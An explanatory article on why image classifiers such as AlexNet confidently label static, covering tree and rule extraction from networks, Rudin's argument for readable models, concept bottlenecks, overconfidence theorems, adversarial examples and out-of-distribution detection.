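In a toy case, the tree does help people find errors. Aytekin trained a very small network to compute the square of a number, x, and converted it into a tree with 16 end points. Many of the branches were impossible, because they tested whether x was below 0.32 after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing them left five end points. One of these applies the formula −1.00x − 0.12 to numbers between −1.16 and 0.11, so anyone who reads the tree can see that the network wrongly gives the square of 0 as −0.12.

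Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion much faster by building only the branches that the data use. They project that an earlier exact method would need about 6 × 10^49 years for a network with 10,000 hidden units. Their own method would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The resulting tree matches the network on all the training and test data. But a new input may turn on a combination of units that no earlier example did, and the tree then has no branch for it until someone goes back to the network's weights to add one. Fooling images look nothing like the training data, so the tree could easily lack the rule that a person investigating the cheetah static would want to read.

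Monke and colleagues also concede that their trees are "too complex to understand", because each question combines many inputs. In a tree for an image classifier, a typical question would be whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values is positive. No question would be about spots, because the conversion doesn't name anything. A person with the full list could check every inequality that leads from the static to its label, but would find nothing to compare with their own idea of a cheetah.

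Writing a network's criterion out as a decision tree makes it explicit, but the tree is far longer than the weights that encode it. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that, in a related type of network, M units are enough to encode a tree with 2^M end points.

### Short rules that imitate the network

The alternative is to give up exactness. A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone trains to imitate the network, and when it consists of rules, people call the process rule extraction. An influential early method is Trepan, from Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It never looks at the weights. It builds a small decision tree by asking the network for labels:

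1. Get the network's label for every training example, and start with a tree that is a single end point.
2. Pick the end point where a further question could most improve agreement with the network. This depends on how many inputs arrive there and how often the tree gets them wrong.
3. Collect at least 1,000 examples that would arrive at that point. If there are too few real ones, make some up and get the network's labels for them.
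4. Add the question that best separates the labels. It can have a form such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. Repeat until each end point almost always has one label, or the tree has 15 questions.

Trepan makes up an example by drawing each input's value at random from those common in the training data. The example must also fit the answers already given on the way down the tree.

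Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, which is the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same label. They tried four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and working out politicians' parties from their votes. The last column below isn't in their paper, but it follows from their figures:

| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in tree | Share of network's errors that the tree misses |
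|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 10% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 60% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 42% |
| Votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 17% |

Each task has only two labels, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. For promoters, they disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the tree is 3 points less accurate than the network. The tree is therefore right and the network wrong on about 5.65% of examples, while the reverse is true on 8.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of examples, and the tree is right on about 60% of those. Someone who studied this tree to learn where the network fails would miss most of the failures, even though the tree's fidelity is 85.7%.

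Fooling images make this worse because they aren't in the test set. If the three hand-written tests for a cheetah agreed with AlexNet on 99% of photographs, they would have 99% fidelity and still correctly reject the static that AlexNet labels "cheetah". So the better the short rule describes a cheetah, the more certain it is to hide AlexNet's mistake. Adding random static to the queries wouldn't help much, since the search needed thousands of generations to get from random static to the images that fool AlexNet.

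Some surrogates imitate the network only near one input. One of them, LIME, makes altered copies of the input, gets the network's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Monke and colleagues had exact formulas for their networks, so they could check LIME and two similar methods, SHAP and BreakDown. The importance that these methods gave to each input differed from the exact value by more than 150% on every dataset, and by up to 10,400% in classification tasks. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap may come from different definitions of "importance". Different definitions are a less likely explanation for the result of a second test, in which most methods gave significantly different explanations for a network and for a tree that computes exactly the same thing.

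Later work on rules has kept the basic compromise. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for a tree that is equivalent to the network on a given set of its decisions, so the two may differ on other inputs. *Editable XAI* (2026) distils a network into a tree and can also turn a user-written tree into a new network, with a pair of units for each question. The user can then make something like the programmer's edit to line 2, but in a network that starts from written rules. This doesn't show that the original network was following those rules.

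### Asking for less than the whole criterion

A person who wants to check a network may need answers only to particular questions about it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for different types of model. The models it considers take only 0s and 1s as inputs and give one of two answers.

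With inputs of 0 and 1, the two-unit network answers "yes" only to (1, 1). Three of the questions look like this:

- **Minimum change.** How many inputs must change to alter the answer for (0, 0)? Both of them.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the "no" for (0, 0)? One value is enough, since x1 = 0 guarantees it whatever x2 is.
- **Counting completions.** If x2 is 1 and x1 is unknown, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? One out of two.

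For large models the difficulty varies:

| Question | Decision trees (generalised) | One-layer networks | Deeper ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the model gets bigger. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

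The results support the common view that trees are easier to explain than neural networks. They don't show whether trees are easier to explain than one-layer networks, and one of the questions is hard to answer even for a tree. They also concern the worst case, so a particular network could be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that interpretability should be defined by computational difficulty. Most people define it by what a human can understand.

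Converting a network into a tree doesn't remove the difficulty. The work is manageable relative to the size of the tree, but the tree equivalent to a network with N hidden units may have 2^N end points. The trees in these results also test one input at a time, while Aytekin's test weighted sums.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. Aytekin's trees fit this argument, since they match the network exactly but are just as unreadable.

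Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's answers for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race directly.

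Her alternative is to use a model that people can read from the start. The usual objection is that this costs accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth for data in which each input already has a meaning, such as a person's age. An algorithm called CORELS found the following rules for predicting an arrest within two years, using data from Broward County, Florida:

```
if the person is male and aged 18-20, predict arrest
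else if aged 21-23 with 2-3 prior offences, predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest
else predict no arrest
```

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is about as accurate as the short list of rules. The short list is also easy to criticise. It predicts arrest for a man of 23 with three prior offences but not for a man of 24 with the same record. A judge can see this difference and decide whether it is reasonable.

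This comparison is limited evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin herself points out, COMPAS is a questionnaire designed by experts and is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. On Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, networks did beat trees learned directly from the data by a standard algorithm, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. Rudin's answer to such results is that older tree algorithms add one question at a time and often miss the best short tree. CORELS searches for the best list of rules as a whole, and took less than a minute on the Florida data.

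She also has a general reason to expect readable models to exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and the larger this collection is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This argument is plausible and fits her experience in criminal justice, credit and energy, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task. Her policy proposal would forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) strengthens the proposal by requiring whoever deploys a black box to prove that no such model exists. Proving that would be very difficult, and according to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions.

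The argument is weakest for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has made image classification much more accurate, and that a short list of rules about individual pixels makes no sense. She instead recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One such network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it was trained on, and it is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. Unlike a surrogate's explanation, these resemblances are part of the network's own calculation. But the network also learns how to measure resemblance during training, so a person can see that it matched two patches without knowing why they counted as similar.

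### Readable rules over learned concepts

Concept bottleneck models take a similar approach, using named properties instead of example pictures. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as f(g(x)). The first part, g, turns the picture into a short list of numbers, one for each concept that people have chosen, such as "wing colour" for birds or "bone spurs" for X-rays of arthritis. The second part, f, computes the answer from those numbers alone. For big cats, f could be as simple as

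cheetah score = 2 × spots − 3 × rosettes + four legs

A person can check and correct this rule. If the model outputs a number that indicates no rosettes on a leopard, the person can also change that number and have f recompute the label.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the first, the parts learn separately, and f learns from concept values that people supplied. In the second, g learns first, and f then learns from g's imperfect output. In the third, joint training, both learn together, and a setting controls how much accurate concepts matter compared with accurate labels. All three methods had about the same error on the final task as an ordinary network, so the readable last step barely reduced accuracy in these tests.

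The concept detectors are still neural networks, and joint training rewards them partly for helping with the label. The number called "spots" could therefore come to carry any information that separates cheetahs from leopards. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used tools that trace a concept's value back to the picture and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. These tools have faults too, so the finding doesn't establish what the detectors respond to, but it is a good reason not to assume that a detector responds to what its name describes.

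Early models of this kind needed people to label the concepts in every training picture. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts that most newer ones avoid this by using CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. The designer only has to type the word "spots", and CLIP's weights determine which pictures count as spotted. This makes the models much less work to build, but it leaves the hard part of the criterion in a large network that nobody has written out as rules. The hand-written cheetah program also left out how to recognize legs, and a concept bottleneck model learns this kind of missing detail in training. If some static happened to satisfy the detector for spots, the model would label it a cheetah and give the readable reason that it has spots.

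## Why static can receive a near-certain label

Training rewards a network for separating labelled pictures by class. To get a low loss on cheetahs and leopards, it only needs a boundary with one animal on each side, and it can learn that boundary without a description of either animal. The boundary divides the whole space of possible images, so static also falls on one side or the other.

### Boundaries and descriptions

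Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for their fooling images was that the region of images that get a label can be much larger than the part its training pictures occupy. An image can therefore lie inside the cheetah region, far from any boundary, and still look nothing like a photograph of a cheetah.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. The dog looks nothing like either vehicle, but no training example required the classifier to use that difference.

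A classifier estimates p(label given image). A generative model estimates p(image), which is how likely the image is to turn up at all. An image can have a tiny p(image) and still receive a near-certain label. Suppose there are only two labels, equally common, and a particular static image has a probability of 10^−5000 among cheetah photographs and 10^−5003 among sofa photographs. The image is a thousand times more likely to be a cheetah photograph than a sofa photograph, so p(cheetah given image) is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. That probability is correct when cheetah and sofa are the only options, even though p(image) is so small that nobody would ever see this image in either set.

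Softmax makes the problem worse because it only compares the labels' scores with each other. If the scores are −50 for "cheetah", −60 for "leopard" and −70 for "sofa", the confidence in "cheetah" is 99.995%. All three labels may fit badly, but the one that fits least badly still gets nearly all the confidence. Ordinary training does not teach a network to spread its confidence evenly across the labels when the image is static.

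Softmax is only part of the cause. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50% confidence. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. When they replaced softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, whose probabilities don't have to sum to 1, the error rate was still 68%. Depth isn't necessary either, since a one-layer softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the noise.

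### The theorem about distant inputs

Hein and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, extreme confidence is unavoidable far enough from the training data. In each linear region, the network computes Vx + a, where V has one row of weights per label. If no region's V contains two identical rows, then for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence in some label arbitrarily close to 1.

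The proof has four steps:

1. A network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line and can't re-enter a region it has left. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in one region for good.
2. In that last region, the score of label k is α(v·x) + a, where v is that label's row of V and a is its extra number. As α grows, each label's score follows a straight line with slope v·x.
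3. Because no two rows are identical, one label has the steepest slope for almost every x. Its lead over each other label eventually grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax gives the leading label a confidence of 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other labels). As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows this happening. It has a single score, which a sigmoid turns into a confidence in "yes": 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). This is the same as softmax with "no" fixed at a score of 0. Scaling the input (0.4, 0.9) gives:

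| Multiple | Input | Score | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.2, 0.45) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.8) | 1.6 | 83% |
| 5 | (2, 4.5) | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 10 | (4, 9) | 12 | 99.9994% |

The last crossing comes at a multiple α of about 0.77, where x1 + x2 passes 1 and the first unit turns on. For every larger α, the score is 1.3α − 1. The input (4, 9) therefore scores higher than (0.4, 0.9) only because it is larger, even though it is no better an example of "yes".

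The condition is needed because the same network also has a region where confidence never rises. The inputs (−1, 1) and (−1000, 1000) are both in this region, where both units are off. The rows for "yes" and "no" are identical there, all zeros, so the confidence stays at 50% however large the input gets. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever have such a region.

A common way to reduce a network's overconfidence is to divide all its scores by a constant before softmax. The theorem still applies. Dividing by 10 cuts the confidence for (4, 9) to 77%, but (40, 90) gets 99.9997%.

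### How far the theorem applies to images

Pixel values have a maximum, here 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly cover images, so they tested the effect on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut every value above 1 back to 1, which made the results valid images again, and 99.9% of them still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight of the values end up at the maximum, so such an image is mostly white with scattered specks. The effect can evidently persist within the valid pixel range, although the proof doesn't guarantee it.

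The theorem also doesn't hold for networks with layer norm, which rescales a layer's results for each input so that their overall size stays about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores in these networks can't grow without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result, that the output of an infinitely wide network stays bounded if the network has even one layer norm.

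A network can give static a near-certain label even if its scores can't grow without limit. Vision transformers use layer norm, which bounds their scores, yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks in the 2025 replication to fool with static. With 1,000 labels, a score that is 12 higher than each of the others gives a confidence of 99.4%, and bounded scores can easily differ by that much.

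There is also evidence that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on increasingly noisy or rotated pictures and on other kinds of data that differed from the training data. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards the single answer that would minimise training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common labels, that answer gives each label a probability of 0.1%. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the later layers' weights poorly and produce small values there, so the biases largely determine the scores.

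This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Kang and colleagues limit the size of the inputs in their mathematical analysis, while Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial examples. The AlexNet results fit this fairly well, since random static got low confidence for a typical label and the static that got 99% came from a long search. These findings also suggest caution about Goodfellow's 98.35%. His noise came from a bell curve centred on 0, so about two-thirds of its values lie outside the range of a valid pixel, and some of the overconfidence probably comes from the scaling effect.

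Some kinds of classifier have low confidence far from the data. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored examples, and each example adds a weight times e^(−γ × distance²) to a label's score, where γ sets how fast the contribution fades. Far from every example, the contributions are close to zero, so all labels get nearly the same score. Hein and colleagues derive the distance needed for this. With ten labels, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two labels, every confidence is within one percentage point of 10% when the input is at least 2.64 from the nearest example.

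An RBF network made no errors on Goodfellow's random noise. However, RBF units respond only near a specific point, so they work poorly when an object moves or changes shape. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every one that resisted small adversarial changes also had a high error on its own training set. The linear behaviour that makes ReLU networks easy to train also lets their scores get so high.

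### Many small effects that add up

The theorem explains confidence on enormous inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier offered an explanation, based on the number of pixels, that works for inputs of ordinary size.

Consider a one-layer classifier, where each label's score is a weighted sum. To raise the "cheetah" score as much as possible while changing each number by at most ε, raise every number that has a positive weight by ε and lower every number that has a negative weight by ε. If there are n numbers and the average weight has size m, the score rises by

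ε × m × n

The change to each number stays tiny, but the total grows with n. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record:

| Image | Numbers | Rise in score | Confidence in "cheetah", starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.03 | 1.03% |
| 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 7.71 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the other scores stay the same. A person couldn't see the change in either image. If the signs of the changes were random instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and the larger image's score would typically move by less than 0.02.

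The same arithmetic shows why a search can find static that scores highly. In static where every number is either 0 or 1, a number is helpful if it is 1 and has a positive weight, or 0 and has a negative one. When exactly half of the 196,608 numbers are helpful, the effects of the helpful and unhelpful numbers cancel out. When 50.4% are helpful, the score is about 7.7 higher, as in the table. A person would see only static in both cases. The search can raise the score by changing one number at a time until slightly more than half are helpful, so it never has to draw anything.

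A deep ReLU network's scores stay close to a weighted sum of the pixels over fairly large changes to the image. When Goodfellow and colleagues added steadily larger amounts of one fixed pattern to a picture of a 4, the scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels stayed the same over long stretches. They also tested the fast gradient sign method, which calculates once how the error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. With a large ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits readable to people, a deep network got 89.4% of test digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

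The account also helps explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If every network is partly a linear classifier, and networks with the same training data learn similar linear parts, an image that fools one should often fool another in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples made using a deep network. When a one-layer classifier also got an example wrong, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, while an RBF network that got one wrong did so 54.3% of the time. They conclude, plausibly, that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes but not all.

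### Training for low confidence on noise

If training doesn't penalize high confidence on static, the obvious remedy is to add a penalty. Hein and colleagues tried two ways. In the simpler one, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of every training batch is noise, and the loss rises with the highest confidence the network gives to any class for each noise image. The network minimizes this part of the loss by spreading its confidence evenly across the classes. The noise images are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are slightly blurred.

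The other method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), adds a search. Before each training step, it alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, moving every value by up to 0.3, and then trains on the altered version. For networks that learned CIFAR-10, the average confidence in the top label was, in per cent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
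|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, which has other labels | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

With ten labels, a network's confidence in its top label can't fall below 10%. CEDA reaches this minimum on plain noise but fails almost completely when someone searches near the noise for inputs that get a confident label, as Goodfellow's noise-trained network did. ACET works both on plain noise and against the search, and its error on ordinary photographs was no higher than with ordinary training (8.44% against 8.87%).

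ACET is a real but limited improvement. It didn't help with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data than noise does. The search in the test also had to stay within 0.3 of its starting image, while the evolutionary searches could go anywhere. And the theorem still holds, so ACET can only raise the multiple at which the network becomes overconfident. The multiple needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

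### An extra label that grows faster

Nguyen and colleagues had given fooling images their own label. The theorem shows that this can fail, because far from the data any label, not just the extra one, can have the steepest slope. Rashid and colleagues solve this with a method called PreLoad. The ordinary scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs, while the extra label's score is a weighted sum of the squares of those outputs, with only positive weights.

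Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit with output t, and the scores are 5t for "cheetah" and 0.1t² for "none of these". At t = 10, "cheetah" leads by 50 to 10, but at t = 100, "none of these" leads by 1,000 to 500 because t² grows faster than t. Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, the extra label eventually scores highest as the input moves away in almost any direction.

Their measure of success is common in this field. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar test pictures, and then count how many unfamiliar ones get past it. The networks with an extra label also trained on 300,000 unrelated images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted:

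| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Plain extra label | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise × 10,000, CIFAR-10 network | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Six realistic test sets, CIFAR-10 network | 51.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Six realistic test sets, CIFAR-100 network | 77.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

The squares solve the problem of distant inputs. But on realistic images a plain extra label works just as well, so the gain there must come from the extra label and the 300,000 images, not the squares.

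### Detecting unfamiliar images in 2025 and 2026

Out-of-distribution detection, the general task of noticing that an input is unlike the training data, remains unsolved. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with detectors that use confidence or similar measures. With the same 95% threshold, these detectors accepted over 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average.

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix this, because the detectors measure how clearly the network favors one label, not whether the image is familiar. A familiar kind of photograph can get low confidence if it shows both a dog and a sofa, and an unfamiliar image can get high confidence if its features match one label. Detectors that look at hidden layers have a similar problem, since training doesn't require the network to develop features that distinguish familiar things from everything else.

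Some of the measured failures may be due to flaws in the test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked popular test sets by eye and found that many of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures, 59.5% in one set, contained an object from ImageNet's own list of labels. Li and colleagues report that detectors did no better than chance on a category of striped textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had noticed that those pictures often show zebras, which are on the list. Detectors still fail on cleaner test sets, though. On the set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built and checked image by image, the best detector accepted 84% of doughnuts as familiar, usually as bagels.

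In tests on very simple artificial images, two detectors that use one network's hidden layers accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while a detector that uses only the network's confidence accepted none. Detectors that did well on photographs often failed on these images. A detector's results on blank images are therefore no guide to its results on photographs, or the reverse, and neither test includes images optimised to be accepted.

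The known remedies all have costs or gaps:

- **Training on outliers.** Li and colleagues found that teaching a network to be unsure about unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. Researchers are still working on this approach, for example in *AOE* (2026), which adjusts the labels that outliers get during training.
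- **An extra label.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice.
- **Larger networks.** These help slowly. Even with the features of ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model, a detector that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar examples couldn't separate the two completely.

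Modelling p(image), as Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014, has since become practical, but the results have been disappointing. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that some such models rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Li and colleagues use single numbers to show why a good model of the data can be a poor detector. Suppose familiar numbers cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2. The most accurate model of the familiar numbers peaks at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. A model that peaks far to the left of 0 fits the data terribly, but it gives 2 a lower likelihood than −2 and so detects unfamiliar numbers better. A good detector has to compare how likely an input is among familiar things with how likely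 it is among unfamiliar ones, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar things in advance.

### Why "cheetah" and not another label

None of this explains why one particular static image was labelled a cheetah and not a centipede. The theorem guarantees that some label will win, but which one depends on the weights, and the linear account doesn't identify it either. Of the random noise that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network, 45.3% was labelled 5 and none was labelled 8. Their CIFAR-10 network most often labelled noise as a frog (49.7%) and never as a truck. They don't explain why some labels were more common than others.

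For the cheetah static, someone could compute how a small change in each pixel value would affect the "cheetah" score. That would give a list of 196,608 small effects. If the linear account is right, the label may depend on their sum rather than on any pattern a person could identify.

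## Whether the static label is a fault or a criterion people do not share

A full list of how each pixel affects the result would explain the arithmetic behind the "cheetah" label, but it wouldn't show whether the label is a fault. People often call such results glitches, which can mean a malfunction, a wrong criterion, or a useful criterion applied where it doesn't hold. The hand-written cheetah program could have any of these problems.

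### What "glitch" could mean

In a malfunction, the computer doesn't carry out its instructions. If a damaged memory chip turned the program's 15% into 75%, the program would reject most cheetahs, and running it on another computer would fix the problem.

When a criterion is wrong, the computer works perfectly but the test is bad. The first version of line 2 counted every dark marking as a spot, so it labelled leopards as cheetahs in the kind of photographs the programmer wanted to sort.

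A useful criterion can also fail on cases it wasn't meant for. Solid spots and four legs distinguish cheetahs from other wild animals quite well. The same test accepts a cheetah-print sofa, but a programmer who meant only to sort safari photographs might not call that an error.

AlexNet did not malfunction when it labelled the static a cheetah, since anyone who repeats its calculation will get the same answer. The label is therefore wrong only relative to what people wanted, and they had not specified what they wanted for static. None of the photographs they labelled was static, and AlexNet was not trained to give such images low confidence.

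It is harder to decide whether AlexNet has a wrong criterion or a useful one that fails on static. The answer depends partly on whether people can see what the network responds to and partly on whether that also helps it label real photographs, and researchers have tested both.

### Whether people can guess the labels

Zhou and Firestone tested people on eight of the static images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Each of 200 volunteers saw all eight at once, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the volunteers, 81% did better than that, and the group as a whole did better than chance on every image. For six of the eight images, the volunteers' most common choice was also the network's.

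Four of the other tests used 48 patterned fooling images. In one, people chose between the network's label and its second choice, for example "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. In another, they chose from all 48 labels. Most people beat chance in each test, even when they were asked only "What is this?" with no mention of a machine.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results by calculating how often people agreed with the network on average:

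| Test | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Both columns describe the same answers. With 48 labels, a person who guesses matches the network on an average of one image out of 48. Anyone who matched it on two images therefore counted as beating chance, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the images.

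An invented example shows how the two figures for static can both be true. Suppose 100 people take the test with eight images and get these results:

| Images matched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 20 | 28 | 22 | 15 | 6 |

Seventy-one people match at least two images, and counting half of the 20 who match one brings the total to 81. The 81% measures how many people pick up anything at all from the static, not how much they pick up. On average, people match only 2.32 images out of eight, or 29%, and just six people match more than half.

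Zhou and Firestone suggest that the comparison is unfair to people, because softmax could also turn a crowd's votes into high confidence. It could, but softmax can turn any small lead into near-certainty if the scores are large enough, so the high confidence wouldn't mean that anyone saw a robin.

### New tests with harder choices

People may have been eliminating labels that were obviously wrong. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the patterned images with four labels for each. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". In the harder version of the test, the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit the image. Average agreement with the network was 28.5% in this version, where guessing gives 25%, and 49.8% when the alternatives were chosen at random.

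The researchers picked the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the image, which partly explains the low agreement between people and the network. But the network could also have chosen any of those labels, and it still had more than 99% confidence in its own. It must have used something in the image that people either didn't see or didn't consider relevant.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested new static, which bears more directly on the cheetah. They started from random pixels, rather than evolved images, and adjusted them by following the slopes until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was confident of a label. People saw three of these images and picked the one they thought matched the label. Their agreement with both networks was at chance, and no single image did significantly better. So a network can confidently label static that people can't connect with the label, even without the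 faint resemblance they found in the older images.

Networks agree with each other far more than they agree with people. In a further experiment, the researchers chose 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. A network and a person, choosing among competing labels, agreed only about 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks.

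Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the main explanation is a computer's ability to register differences in brightness too small for a person to notice. Some images that fool networks differ from ordinary ones only in colour or in the object's pose, which people see easily and disregard. The researchers also describe an experiment in which every picture in a training set contained one pixel that indicated its label. The networks learned to classify the pictures by that pixel alone, a criterion that is easy to describe but that few people would think of using.

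### Networks that learned from wrong labels

The experiments with people don't show whether what networks respond to is useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) with adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures altered slightly so that a network mislabels them.

They use "feature" for any number that someone can compute from an image. For a task with two labels, written as +1 and −1, they define

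usefulness = average of (label × feature)

robust usefulness = average of (lowest value of label × feature after any permitted small alteration)

Suppose +1 means "cheetah" and −1 means "sofa", and two features both equal +1 on every cheetah and −1 on every sofa. The first measures spots, and the second adds up faint differences across thousands of pixels. Both have a usefulness of 1. Suppose also that an unnoticeable alteration can shift the first by 0.2 and the second by 3. The robust usefulness of the spots is then 0.8, so they still indicate the right label. The robust usefulness of the faint sum is −2, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one. This makes the faint sum a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training doesn't reward relying on spots over the faint sum, because it uses unaltered photographs, on which both features are equally useful.

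To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Take each training picture and choose a new label for it, either at random or by a fixed rule.
3. Alter the picture very slightly, until the network gives it the new label.
4. Store the altered picture with the new label.
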